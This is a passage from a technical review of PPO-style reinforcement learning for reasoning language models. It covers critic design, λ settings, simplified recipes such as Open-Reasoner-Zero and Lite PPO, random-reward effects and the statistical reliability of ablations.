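The second term penalizes any variation within the response. With unlimited data, the true success probabilities would still minimize the average loss, so the problem comes from learning from limited samples. Neighboring tokens also produce similar gradients because the text preceding them is almost identical, which reinforces the effect of the shared target.

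Li and colleagues apply the critic's loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, and at one more point near the end of long responses. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

| Base model | PPO | GRPO | PPO, critic trained at a few points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |

The gain is large at 4B and modest at 8B. Up to eight evenly spaced points also worked, while 16 or 64 gave results close to ordinary PPO. Three random points scored only 36.59 at 4B, slightly below PPO. Random points, like fixed points, reduce the number of similar updates and limit the penalty on variation, so the proposed explanation does not fully account for the gain from fixed points.

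### The unsettled choice of the actor's λ

All the recent repairs use λ = 1 for the critic, but they disagree about the actor.

| Study | Critic's λ | Actor's λ |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1 | 0.95 to 0.99 worked best |
| *VAPO* | 1 | Depends on length |
| *Start Classifying* | 1 | 1 worked best |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1 | 1 |

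Open-Reasoner-Zero also uses λ = 1, and Ahmadian and colleagues found it best for short chat responses.

A critic that predicts nearly the same value throughout a response could explain why λ = 1 often works well. Such a critic's prediction errors are close to zero until the last token, where the reward arrives. At λ = 0.95, only the last few dozen tokens then receive a useful signal. At λ = 1, every token does, and PPO behaves much like a method that subtracts the prompt's average reward from each response's reward. This may be why PPO and GRPO score so similarly in Li and colleagues' table.

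Yuan and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way. At λ = 0.99, the final reward has a weight of only 0.00004 for a token 1,000 positions before the end, yet AIME accuracy was 12.5 points higher than at λ = 1. Their critic must have predicted something useful about partial solutions, even though it was trained on the same kind of shared target that produced flat predictions in Li and colleagues' models. A larger critic may distinguish between partial solutions better, since Yuan and colleagues' model had 32 billion parameters and Li and colleagues' had 4 and 8 billion. Measuring the true value of partial solutions at 32B, as Li and colleagues did at the smaller sizes, would test this.

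## Stripped-down PPO for reasoning models

VC-PPO and VAPO fix PPO by adding components. In 2025, other teams removed components, and some of them trained strong reasoning models with the simplified algorithm. These teams disagreed about which components to keep, especially the critic.

### PPO with a critic and little else

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, ran PPO directly on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, skipping supervised fine-tuning. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, with no extra reward for following a format. The recipe has no KL penalty and no entropy bonus, and it sets both λ and the discount factor to 1. The advantage and the critic's target then become

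$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{R}_t = R.$$

The team calls this vanilla PPO, but the policy takes exactly one gradient step per batch, so ratio clipping never takes effect. This is the algorithm that Ahmadian and colleagues called Vanilla PG.

Other parts of the recipe are less minimal. Each batch has 128 prompts with 64 responses each, or 8,192 responses, and advantages are whitened over the batch. The critic starts from the base model with a random output layer. It takes 12 gradient steps per batch at five times the policy's learning rate, and this heavy training may partly substitute for the critic pretraining in VC-PPO. The 32B model also had a final stage of 100 steps on 13,000 problems that it had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts.

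The table compares it with two critic-free models trained from the same 32B base. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team also tested DAPO's released model itself.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.1 | 36.0 | 92.2 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek's model, trained with GRPO | 47.0 | – | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| DAPO, published score | 50.0 | – | – | – |
| DAPO, retested | 48.3 | 37.9 | 71.8 | 16.0 |

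On AIME 2024, all the scores are within one problem of each other. The low DAPO scores in the last two columns probably reflect answers that the grader could not parse, since guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would give 25. The results show that a plain critic-based method can match good critic-free ones, but not that it beats them. The team also reports needing a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but comparing step counts reveals little about compute unless the steps were equally large.

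### What the Open-Reasoner-Zero ablations changed

With λ = 0.95 instead of 1, the training reward rose much more slowly and response length collapsed. A KL penalty slowed training whether the team put it in the reward or in the loss, and the 7B model did best with neither. In an earlier test on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, λ = 1 without a KL loss again gave the most stable run. A discount factor below 1 shortened responses because it makes a reward worth more when the response ends sooner.

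Performance plateaued early when the model was trained on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, but kept improving with the team's own 57,000 problems. The larger set is also more varied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The conference version of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also reports that the same recipe worked in other domains and model families.

The λ and KL comparisons ran for about 200 steps, while the 32B model trained for more than 1,000. They are therefore good evidence about how quickly a model improves early in training, but weaker evidence about its final performance.

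### What the critic learned about repetition

The Open-Reasoner-Zero team chose PPO over GRPO because GRPO broke down late in training. In the 7B setting, GRPO's reward became unstable around step 240, and soon nearly every response repeated itself until it hit the length limit. PPO stayed stable for the 400 steps shown, which the team credits to the critic having learned to predict low rewards for repetitive text. GRPO, by contrast, rewards every part of a correct response, including any repetitive stretch.

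At λ = 1, however, the critic is only a baseline, so its low predictions inside a loop make the update less noisy without adding any penalty for repetition. Suppose a response has a 50% chance of success until it falls into a loop and a 10% chance from then on. If it fails, PPO gives the token that started the loop an advantage of −0.5 and the tokens inside the loop −0.1. Subtracting an average reward of 0.5 for the prompt instead gives all of these tokens −0.5. But averaged over successes and failures, both methods give the token that starts the loop an advantage of −0.4.

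Lower noise could still be why PPO didn't collapse. But the original GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length, so a wrong answer that loops for 8,000 tokens gets one-eighth the penalty per token of one that ends after 1,000. If the GRPO run used that formula, the division alone could have caused its collapse.

A cleaner test would change only the critic, replacing it with the mean reward of the other 63 responses to the same prompt. That mean would have a standard error of at most about 0.06, so the test would show whether the critic's predictions within a response add anything to a good baseline for the prompt.

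### Testing tricks by model and difficulty

*Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) started from a simple method and tested popular additions to it separately. The starting method combines PPO's clipped loss with REINFORCE advantages and has no critic or KL penalty. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in both base and aligned (already post-trained) versions.

They also varied difficulty, using three sets of 5,000 problems. The easy set is mostly grade-school mathematics, the medium set contains the easiest problems from the DeepMath collection, and the hard set is weighted toward DeepMath's difficult problems. They removed many true-or-false questions because a model can answer them correctly after faulty reasoning. Each batch had 128 prompts with eight responses each, and they evaluated the results on six mathematics tests.

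**Normalization.** Dividing advantages by a standard deviation hurt on easy problems and made little difference on hard ones. If the policy answers 99% of a batch correctly, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.1, so the division makes every advantage ten times as large. The best combination subtracted the group's mean and divided by the batch's standard deviation. The benefit is more likely to come from using one divisor for every prompt than from a smaller gradient, which is the team's explanation. In such an easy batch, dividing by the batch's standard deviation makes the gradient larger. It also enlarges advantages more than dividing by the group's own standard deviation would, since a group with one wrong answer in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33 and its advantages would only triple.

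Raising the upper clipping limit helped the aligned models and slowed the fall in their entropy. It did little for the base models and sometimes lowered their accuracy. Before the change, clipping affected only about 0.3% of their tokens. For the aligned 4B model, accuracy rose with the limit up to 0.32, the highest value tried, while the 8B model did best at 0.28. The team suggests a "scaling law" for small models, but a few settings on one model are weak evidence for it.

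PPO implementations can average the loss within each response and then across responses, or over all tokens at once. The first method gives each response equal weight, so a token in a 100-token response counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token response. Averaging over all tokens makes them count equally, which gives the longer response ten times the weight of the shorter one. This worked better for the 8B base model, especially on hard problems, but usually worse for the aligned model.

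Dropping truncated responses from the update helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens but did little at 20,000. Most responses truncated at 20,000 tokens were repeating themselves and would never have finished. Many of those truncated at 8,000 were sound solutions that were cut off, so counting them as failures penalized the policy for sound reasoning.

Reinforcement learning raised the aligned models' accuracy by only about 2%, so rankings of tricks on those models depend on small differences. The team plots its results as smoothed curves, with shading that shows fluctuation within a run, not differences between seeds. The finding that a trick's effect depends on model type is still useful because it explains how two careful papers can recommend opposite settings.

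### Lite PPO and the missing critic

Based on these tests, *Tricks or Traps?* proposes Lite PPO for base models. It adds only two techniques to the clipped loss: the mixed normalization and averaging over tokens. Lite PPO beat GRPO and DAPO on both base models. On the 4B model, it kept improving, while the other two peaked and then collapsed.

Despite its name, Lite PPO has no critic, which is PPO's largest component. Its "vanilla PPO loss" means only the clipped objective, whereas Open-Reasoner-Zero's "vanilla PPO" keeps the critic and makes clipping irrelevant.

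| Part | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Lite PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Yes, as large as the policy | None |
| Baseline | Critic's prediction for each partial response | Mean reward of the group |
| Ratio clipping | Present but unable to act | Present |
| Divisor for advantages | Batch standard deviation | Batch standard deviation |
| KL penalty | None | None |
| Responses per prompt | 64 | 8 |
| Responses per batch | 8,192 | 1,024 |

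Lite PPO is nearly the same as the second version of *REINFORCE++*, and *Tricks or Traps?* lists that paper's first author, Jian Hu, as a co-author. The study therefore supports an existing critic-free method more than it simplifies PPO, and it never compares Lite PPO with a version that has a critic.

*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) raises an objection to keeping PPO's clipping rule after removing the critic. The rule sets no upper limit on the ratio when the advantage is negative, so a token with a ratio of 5 gets five times the usual push downward. When all tokens in a response share one advantage, a harmless token in a wrong answer takes this full penalty. Accurate credit for each token would give it an advantage near zero, and the large ratio would matter little. Bounding the ratio when the advantage is negative as well kept entropy higher, and the share of problems solved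 within 64 attempts rose during training, whereas it fell with GRPO. The objection also applies to Lite PPO, which uses the same loss.

Another option is to keep the critic but make it smaller. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter policy with two critics of 1.7 billion parameters each. This setup outperformed PPO with a full-size critic, used 20% less peak memory, and saved about 20 seconds per step. These savings weaken the case for removing the critic, which rests largely on the memory and time a critic requires.

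### Ceiling and speed

A short ablation can't tell whether a change makes the final model better or only gets it there sooner. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, built a study around this distinction, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps. To each run they fitted the curve

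$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so the team treats smaller differences as noise.

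Larger batches slowed learning but raised the ceiling. With a batch size of 768, the fitted ceiling was 0.610 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ was about 2,500 GPU-hours. With 2,048, the ceiling was 0.645 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ was about 10,900. According to the fitted curves, the smaller-batch run had made 90% of its eventual gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, and the larger-batch run only 37%. The smaller batch would therefore look better in an ablation that ended there, despite its lower ceiling. Longer responses also slowed learning and raised the ceiling. In the study's largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the next 50,000.

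The team first changed one design choice at a time in a recipe resembling GRPO. It then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reverted each one in turn, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run.

| Choice | Effect when added early | Effect of removing it from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the output layer | Ceiling up from 0.52 to 0.61 | Ceiling within 0.02 |
| CISPO's loss instead of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling | Ceiling within 0.02, slower learning |
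| Dropping prompts with uniform results | Higher ceiling | Ceiling within 0.02 |
| Batch instead of group standard deviation | About the same | Ceiling within 0.02 |
| Sending each new policy to the samplers at once | Similar ceiling, much faster learning | Ceiling within 0.02, slower learning |

Removing several choices that had seemed decisive when they were added hardly changed the performance ceiling. The precision fix and CISPO probably overlap. Higher precision shrinks the mismatch between sampling and training probabilities, and CISPO tolerates that mismatch better than DAPO's clipping rule, so either one may be enough. Khatri and colleagues still advise keeping both. Removing the precision fix from ScaleRL did hurt a larger mixture-of-experts model. CISPO also performed about equally well over a wide range of clipping limits, whereas changing DAPO's upper limit changed the ceiling.

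In the early tests, the precision fix alone brought the fitted ceiling to 0.61, the same as for the full recipe, but that version became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The other additions mainly sped up training and allowed it to continue for longer.

None of these runs had a critic or a KL penalty, so the largest ablation of reinforcement learning for reasoning does not show whether a critic would raise or lower the level at which performance plateaus, or only change how fast training reaches it.

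*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), a later ablation of GRPO's loss, has the same gap. Training on raw rewards, with no baseline, was unstable even for larger models that started out strong. Removing both the probability ratio and clipping did no harm, and the simplified method beat GRPO on 17 of 27 tasks. If the tasks were independent, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so this is better evidence that the simpler loss is adequate than that it is superior. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues removed the same two components, both of their runs collapsed within 180 steps.

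### Does λ = 1 make separate values unnecessary?

Open-Reasoner-Zero and the value-calibrated recipes both claim to make PPO work for long reasoning, and both have results from Qwen2.5-32B. VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024 and Open-Reasoner-Zero 48, but they differ in data, loss and much else. It is more informative to compare Open-Reasoner-Zero, which is itself a version of plain PPO, with the plain PPO in the VAPO paper, which scored 5 on the same model, 43 points lower. Much of what VAPO repaired was evidently defaults inherited from chat training, which one can also avoid without adding anything to PPO.

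Yuan and colleagues introduced separate λ values for the critic and the policy because a λ below 1 keeps the final reward from reaching the critic's targets for early tokens. Setting both to 1 also fixes this, since every target is then the reward itself. It also makes a badly initialized critic less harmful, because the critic's errors add noise to the policy's update but no longer bias it. This may be why Open-Reasoner-Zero could start with a random output layer and no critic pretraining.

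Using λ = 1 throughout gives up the noise reduction that a lower λ offers the policy. Yuan and colleagues argue that compute is limited, so the policy should use a lower λ to converge faster. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team argues that large-scale training supplies enough data to average the noise away. Both teams could be right for the batch sizes they used.

Their ablations changed different things, so they do not settle the question. Open-Reasoner-Zero used one λ for both networks, so its run at λ = 0.95 could have failed because of the critic's targets, the policy's advantages or both.

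| Critic's λ | Policy's λ | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Open-Reasoner-Zero: slow learning, collapsed length |
| 1 | 1 | Open-Reasoner-Zero: stable; Yuan and colleagues: 29.4% on AIME |
| 1 | 0.95 to 0.99 | Yuan and colleagues: 41% to 42% on AIME |
| 0.95 | 1 | Neither team reports one |

The missing row would show how much of the failure at λ = 0.95 comes from the critic's targets alone. If that run learned almost as well as the one with λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, the failure would come mainly from the policy's reliance on the critic.

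A team could use Open-Reasoner-Zero's public code to test whether separate λ values for the policy and critic still help when the critic's λ is 1. It would compare policy λ values of 0.95, 0.99 and 1, with and without critic pretraining, at batch sizes of, say, 512 and 8,192 responses. Each setting would need several seeds and enough training to fit a ceiling to each run. If the lower values did better only with small batches, or reached the same ceiling sooner, their benefit would be noise reduction, and λ = 1 with enough data would be a full substitute. If 0.99 reached a higher ceiling even with large batches, the critic would be supplying useful credit for individual steps that λ = 1 discards. If it reached a lower ceiling, the critic's errors would still be harming the policy, however good the pretraining.

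## Why findings from one setting fail in another

The same change to PPO can be harmless in one experiment and do serious damage in another, because removing a part of the algorithm hurts only where the problem it prevents would occur. Most conflicting results come from differences in six conditions: response length, the number of gradient steps per batch (which determines how stale the data gets), the type of reward, the batch size, the starting model, and the measure of success.

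### Clipping in image generation

Removing ratio clipping did no harm in the Cohere chat runs, but it hurt training in a study of image generation. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train Stable Diffusion 2, which generates images from text. The model starts from random noise and removes it over 50 steps, each of which counts as one action, and a reward model scores the finished image. On three tasks, which required objects of the right color, shape or texture, training without clipping was less stable and ended at a lower reward.

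The chat runs kept a KL penalty that restrained the policy, while the diffusion runs had no such penalty and used a learning rate ten times as high. The diffusion runs also clipped much more tightly, with ε = 0.0001. If the probability of each of 50 actions rose to that limit, the whole sequence would become 0.5% more likely. At the usual ε of 0.2, a 50-token response could become about 9,100 times as likely. Removing clipping therefore probably took away a much stronger restraint in the diffusion runs than in the chat runs.

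The ranking of PPO and REINFORCE also reverses between settings. On unseen prompts, PPO scored higher than REINFORCE with a baseline on color (0.682 to 0.635), shape (0.566 to 0.535) and texture (0.691 to 0.666). This version of PPO has no critic, so its lead must come mainly from reusing samples with the probability ratio and clipping. In the chat experiments, PPO most likely did poorly because it relied on a critic.

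Gupta and colleagues removed clipping without changing the other settings, as the original PPO paper did. A lower learning rate might have closed part of the gap. They don't report how many runs the clipping ablation used.

### How training conditions change the answer

Longer responses raise the total KL penalty and, when λ is below 1, make more of the advantages depend on the critic's predictions. Taking more gradient steps per batch, or training on responses from an older version of the policy, moves more probability ratios far enough for clipping to take effect. The Cohere runs took only two gradient steps per batch, so they are weak evidence about training with 16.

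The KL penalty and similar restraints matter more when the reward is learned. Ackermann and colleagues found this by comparing learned and non-learned graders on the same math problems. Xu and colleagues' ablation shows a contrast between chat and code, but this is weaker evidence because the model's size and training changed along with the reward.

A larger batch leaves less noise for a critic or a low λ to remove, which fits Wei and colleagues' comparison of PPO and GRPO. How much a larger batch helps can also depend on how often the model succeeds before training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one particular movie quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time before training, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about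 0.5% and never learned it. In a batch of 64 responses, a 3.5% success rate gives about two successes on average, while a 0.5% rate gives none 73% of the time. A batch of 512 would give the weaker model between two and three successes on average.

### Gains that depend on the model family

Most ablations for reasoning use Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* found that these models can improve even when the reward carries no information. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used DAPO to train a Qwen model and a Llama model with correct and random rewards. The table shows their results on MATH-500 and three of their logic tests: SynLogic, BBH and the Operation part of KOR-Bench.

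| Test | Model | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Operation | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Operation | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| SynLogic | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| SynLogic | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| BBH | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 |
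| BBH | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6 | 49.1 | 32.1 |

On MATH-500, Qwen gained 30.2 points from training with correct rewards and 16.7 from training with random ones. If more than half the improvement requires no information about the answers, changes to PPO have less room to make a difference. An ablation on this model and test could find a part of PPO unnecessary simply because almost any training works. Random rewards gave Llama no such gain, and they lowered both models' scores on BBH.

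One explanation is that Qwen saw the test problems during pretraining. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, can complete the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards can help without memorization. Neither of their models could complete any Operation problem in this way, yet random rewards improved both on that test. They argue that such rewards work when the model can already solve many of the problems within several attempts.

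Learning the answer format may explain much of the gain in mathematics. In the same experiments, a reward for correct formatting alone raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 14.5 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only brought it up to the score it already had without a chat template. On Operation, however, the formatting reward added 10.0 points and random rewards added 26.4, so learning the format can't explain all of the gain.

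Results also depend on the training prompts. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards can help when all the prompts come from a narrow area where the model is already strong. With a broad mixture of prompts, random rewards raised entropy and made the model worse. *Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It also notes that the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models.

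### One attempt or many

Two measures of the same runs can support opposite conclusions. Suppose one policy solves an easy problem 90% of the time and never solves a hard one, while another solves the easy problem 40% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the first policy averages 45% and the second 22.5%. With 64 attempts per problem, the first policy still solves one of the two problems, while the second solves both about 96% of the time. A change that concentrates probability on familiar solutions can therefore improve single-attempt accuracy while lowering the success rate over many attempts.

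*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports one such disagreement. It replaced the group mean in GRPO with a constant so that the policy learned only from correct responses or only from wrong ones. Accuracy with one attempt per problem was about the same in all versions. An earlier study had found that learning only from wrong responses was better, but mainly when each problem allowed many attempts.

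### Which combinations researchers have tested

In the table below, "tested" means a study compared versions of the part under at least two values of the condition, with little else changed. For the measure of success, it means a study scored the same runs by different kinds of measure. "Indirect" means the evidence comes from experiments that also differed in other ways, and a dash means these studies have neither kind of evidence.

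| Part | Response length | Gradient steps | Kind of reward | Batch size | Starting model | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping | Indirect | Tested | Indirect | – | Tested | Indirect |
| Critic or group average | Tested | – | Indirect | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Policy's λ | Indirect | – | Indirect | – | Indirect | Indirect |
| Advantage whitening | – | – | Indirect | – | Tested | Tested |
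| Value clipping | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| KL penalty | Indirect | – | Tested | – | Tested | Tested |
| Entropy bonus | – | – | Indirect | – | Indirect | – |
| Moving or reset reference | – | – | Indirect | – | Tested | Tested |
| Pretraining loss | – | – | – | – | Tested | Tested |

Studies have directly tested only one part of each of the first four conditions. Most of the evidence on length and reward comes from comparing chat studies with reasoning studies, and the two often differ in all six conditions. Even an entry marked "tested" may rest on only two model sizes from one family.

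### How large a gap is convincing

Some conflicts between studies may be noise. On TL;DR, Ahmadian and colleagues report win rates of 67.6% for PPO and 70.4% for Vanilla PG, each from 1,000 test prompts. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.676 \times 0.324 + 0.704 \times 0.296}{1000}} \approx 0.021.$$

The gap of 2.8 points is about 1.4 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 6.9 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that Vanilla PG is better. On HH, the gap is 7.2 points with Pythia (3.4 standard errors) and 20.3 points with Llama (more than 9 standard errors), and the Llama gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts.

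This calculation treats the two sets of outcomes as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for both, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error on TL;DR would fall to about 1.5 points, and the gap would still be just under two standard errors.

Variation between training runs, by contrast, increases the standard error. If repeated runs of each method had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between one run of each would rise to 3.5 points. The Llama gap would equal two standard errors if the standard deviation were about 7 points. A standard deviation that large is possible when some runs fail outright, as two of Huang and colleagues' four 1B runs did. The Llama PPO model's very short responses suggest a bad run.

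The choice of checkpoint adds another uncertainty. Ahmadian and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest reward on the test prompts, then reported its win rate on those same prompts. This can make every method look better than it is, especially one whose reward fluctuates a lot. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set would avoid this.

### Thirty problems and one seed

AIME 2024, the most common test in the reasoning ablations, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine already trained models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the most variation on the small tests, and recommend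 at least ten evaluations on a test as small as AIME. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

Averaging more answers per problem makes scores less noisy. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports standard errors on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points with 16 answers per problem, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. *TGRL* (2026) repeated 16-answer evaluations five times on AIME and AMC, another small competition test, and the scores typically had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points. Many published ablations report gains no larger than these standard deviations.

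Sampling more answers per problem cannot make up for having few problems. If the effect of a change varies across problems with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gain on 30 problems has a standard error of 3.7 points even with unlimited answers per problem.

Reevaluation can change a headline result considerably. Oat-Zero-7B, the model presented with Dr. GRPO, originally scored 43.3% (13 of 30 problems) on AIME 2024 in a single evaluation. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured an average of 28.0% over ten evaluations with different sampling settings. The 7B version of Open-Reasoner-Zero did better on reevaluation and beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on five of six tests.

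Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most models trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model do not improve on it significantly. Their main figure compares the gains with the spread of single evaluations, which is too strict a test because the scores are averages of ten evaluations and vary less. STILL-3, for example, gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024, about 2.6 standard errors by their numbers. But it gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025, so even a gain that exceeds evaluation noise may not carry over to new problems.

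Repeating the evaluation also doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained GRPO and a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions, using three seeds for each. With 256 attempts per problem, the variant scored 2.3 to 4.4 points higher than GRPO on every seed. With one attempt, it scored higher on only one seed, the one used for the paper's main results.

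How many seeds an ablation needs depends on how noisy its results are. For a standard deviation $s$ between runs and a true difference $d$, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference gives

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs per method. With a standard deviation of 5 points, each method needs 16 runs to detect a difference of 5 points, about 44 for 3 points and 100 for 2 points. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports much steadier results by averaging 32 answers per problem over six tests. Its scores varied by about half a point between seeds, and its gain of roughly 2 points appeared in all six paired runs, three at each of two model sizes. Broader tests can therefore save a great deal of training.

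Three runs can show that a ranking is unreliable, but they are too few to measure the variation well, a limit that *DyJR* (2026) acknowledges for its own comparisons. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the one observed across three runs. Runs that differ only in their seed can also miss most of the variation. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), the training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in each of three settings. The rest came from which batch of sampled responses the model trained on and from unexplained differences between runs.

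### Uneven comparisons

Running more seeds does not make a comparison fair if one method gets more tuning than the other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tuning the comparison method with at least as much care and compute as the proposed one, and stating the budget. If two methods are equally good, the one given the larger search will tend to score higher. For example, if scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points for reasons unrelated to the settings, the best of ten trials will be about 3 points above average, while a single trial will be average in expectation. Running the chosen settings again with new seeds removes this advantage.

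A comparison can be unfair even when each method gets the same number of tuning trials, if the range of settings searched suits only one of them. For example, PPO may have needed a lower learning rate than any the Cohere team tried. Removing a component of PPO can also change which settings work best, so each version needs its own search.

When an ablation adds parts in a fixed order, the improvement credited to each part depends on which parts are already present, as with the separate λ values in VC-PPO.

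An ablation should also measure an outcome other than the training reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The Cohere tests of λ and clipping and the diffusion test of clipping all used the training reward as their outcome. Their results show how well a method optimizes its reward, but when that reward is learned, they don't establish that the responses improved.

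### An ablation that would transfer

A transferable ablation has to vary the conditions that might change its result. To test ratio clipping, a team could train models from two families with and without it, using two or 16 gradient steps per batch and either a rule-based or a learned grader on the same problems. Testing every combination takes 16 configurations, or 80 runs with five seeds each. The runs with and without clipping should start from the same checkpoints and use the same prompts and seeds, and each seed should change the order of the training data.

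Before the main runs, the team would tune each version within each condition, using the same number of trials and a learning-rate range wide enough that the best value is not at its edge. It would choose checkpoints on a validation set and evaluate them on several hundred problems published after both starting models were released. The results should include the training reward and accuracy with one attempt and with many. The team would also do a few runs with random rewards to measure how much of the improvement does not depend on information about the answers.

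The most important result is how much the effect of clipping changes between two and 16 steps. With 80 runs, each combination of clipping and step count has 20. If runs within a configuration have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of that change is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{4}{20}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points},$$

so the experiment could reliably detect a change of about 2.5 points. The same runs would also show whether the effect depends on the grader or the model family.

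If removing clipping hurt only at 16 steps, with both graders and both families, stale data would be the likely cause. The team could then publish a prediction for an untested setting, such as an agent trained on responses from an older policy, before running the test.
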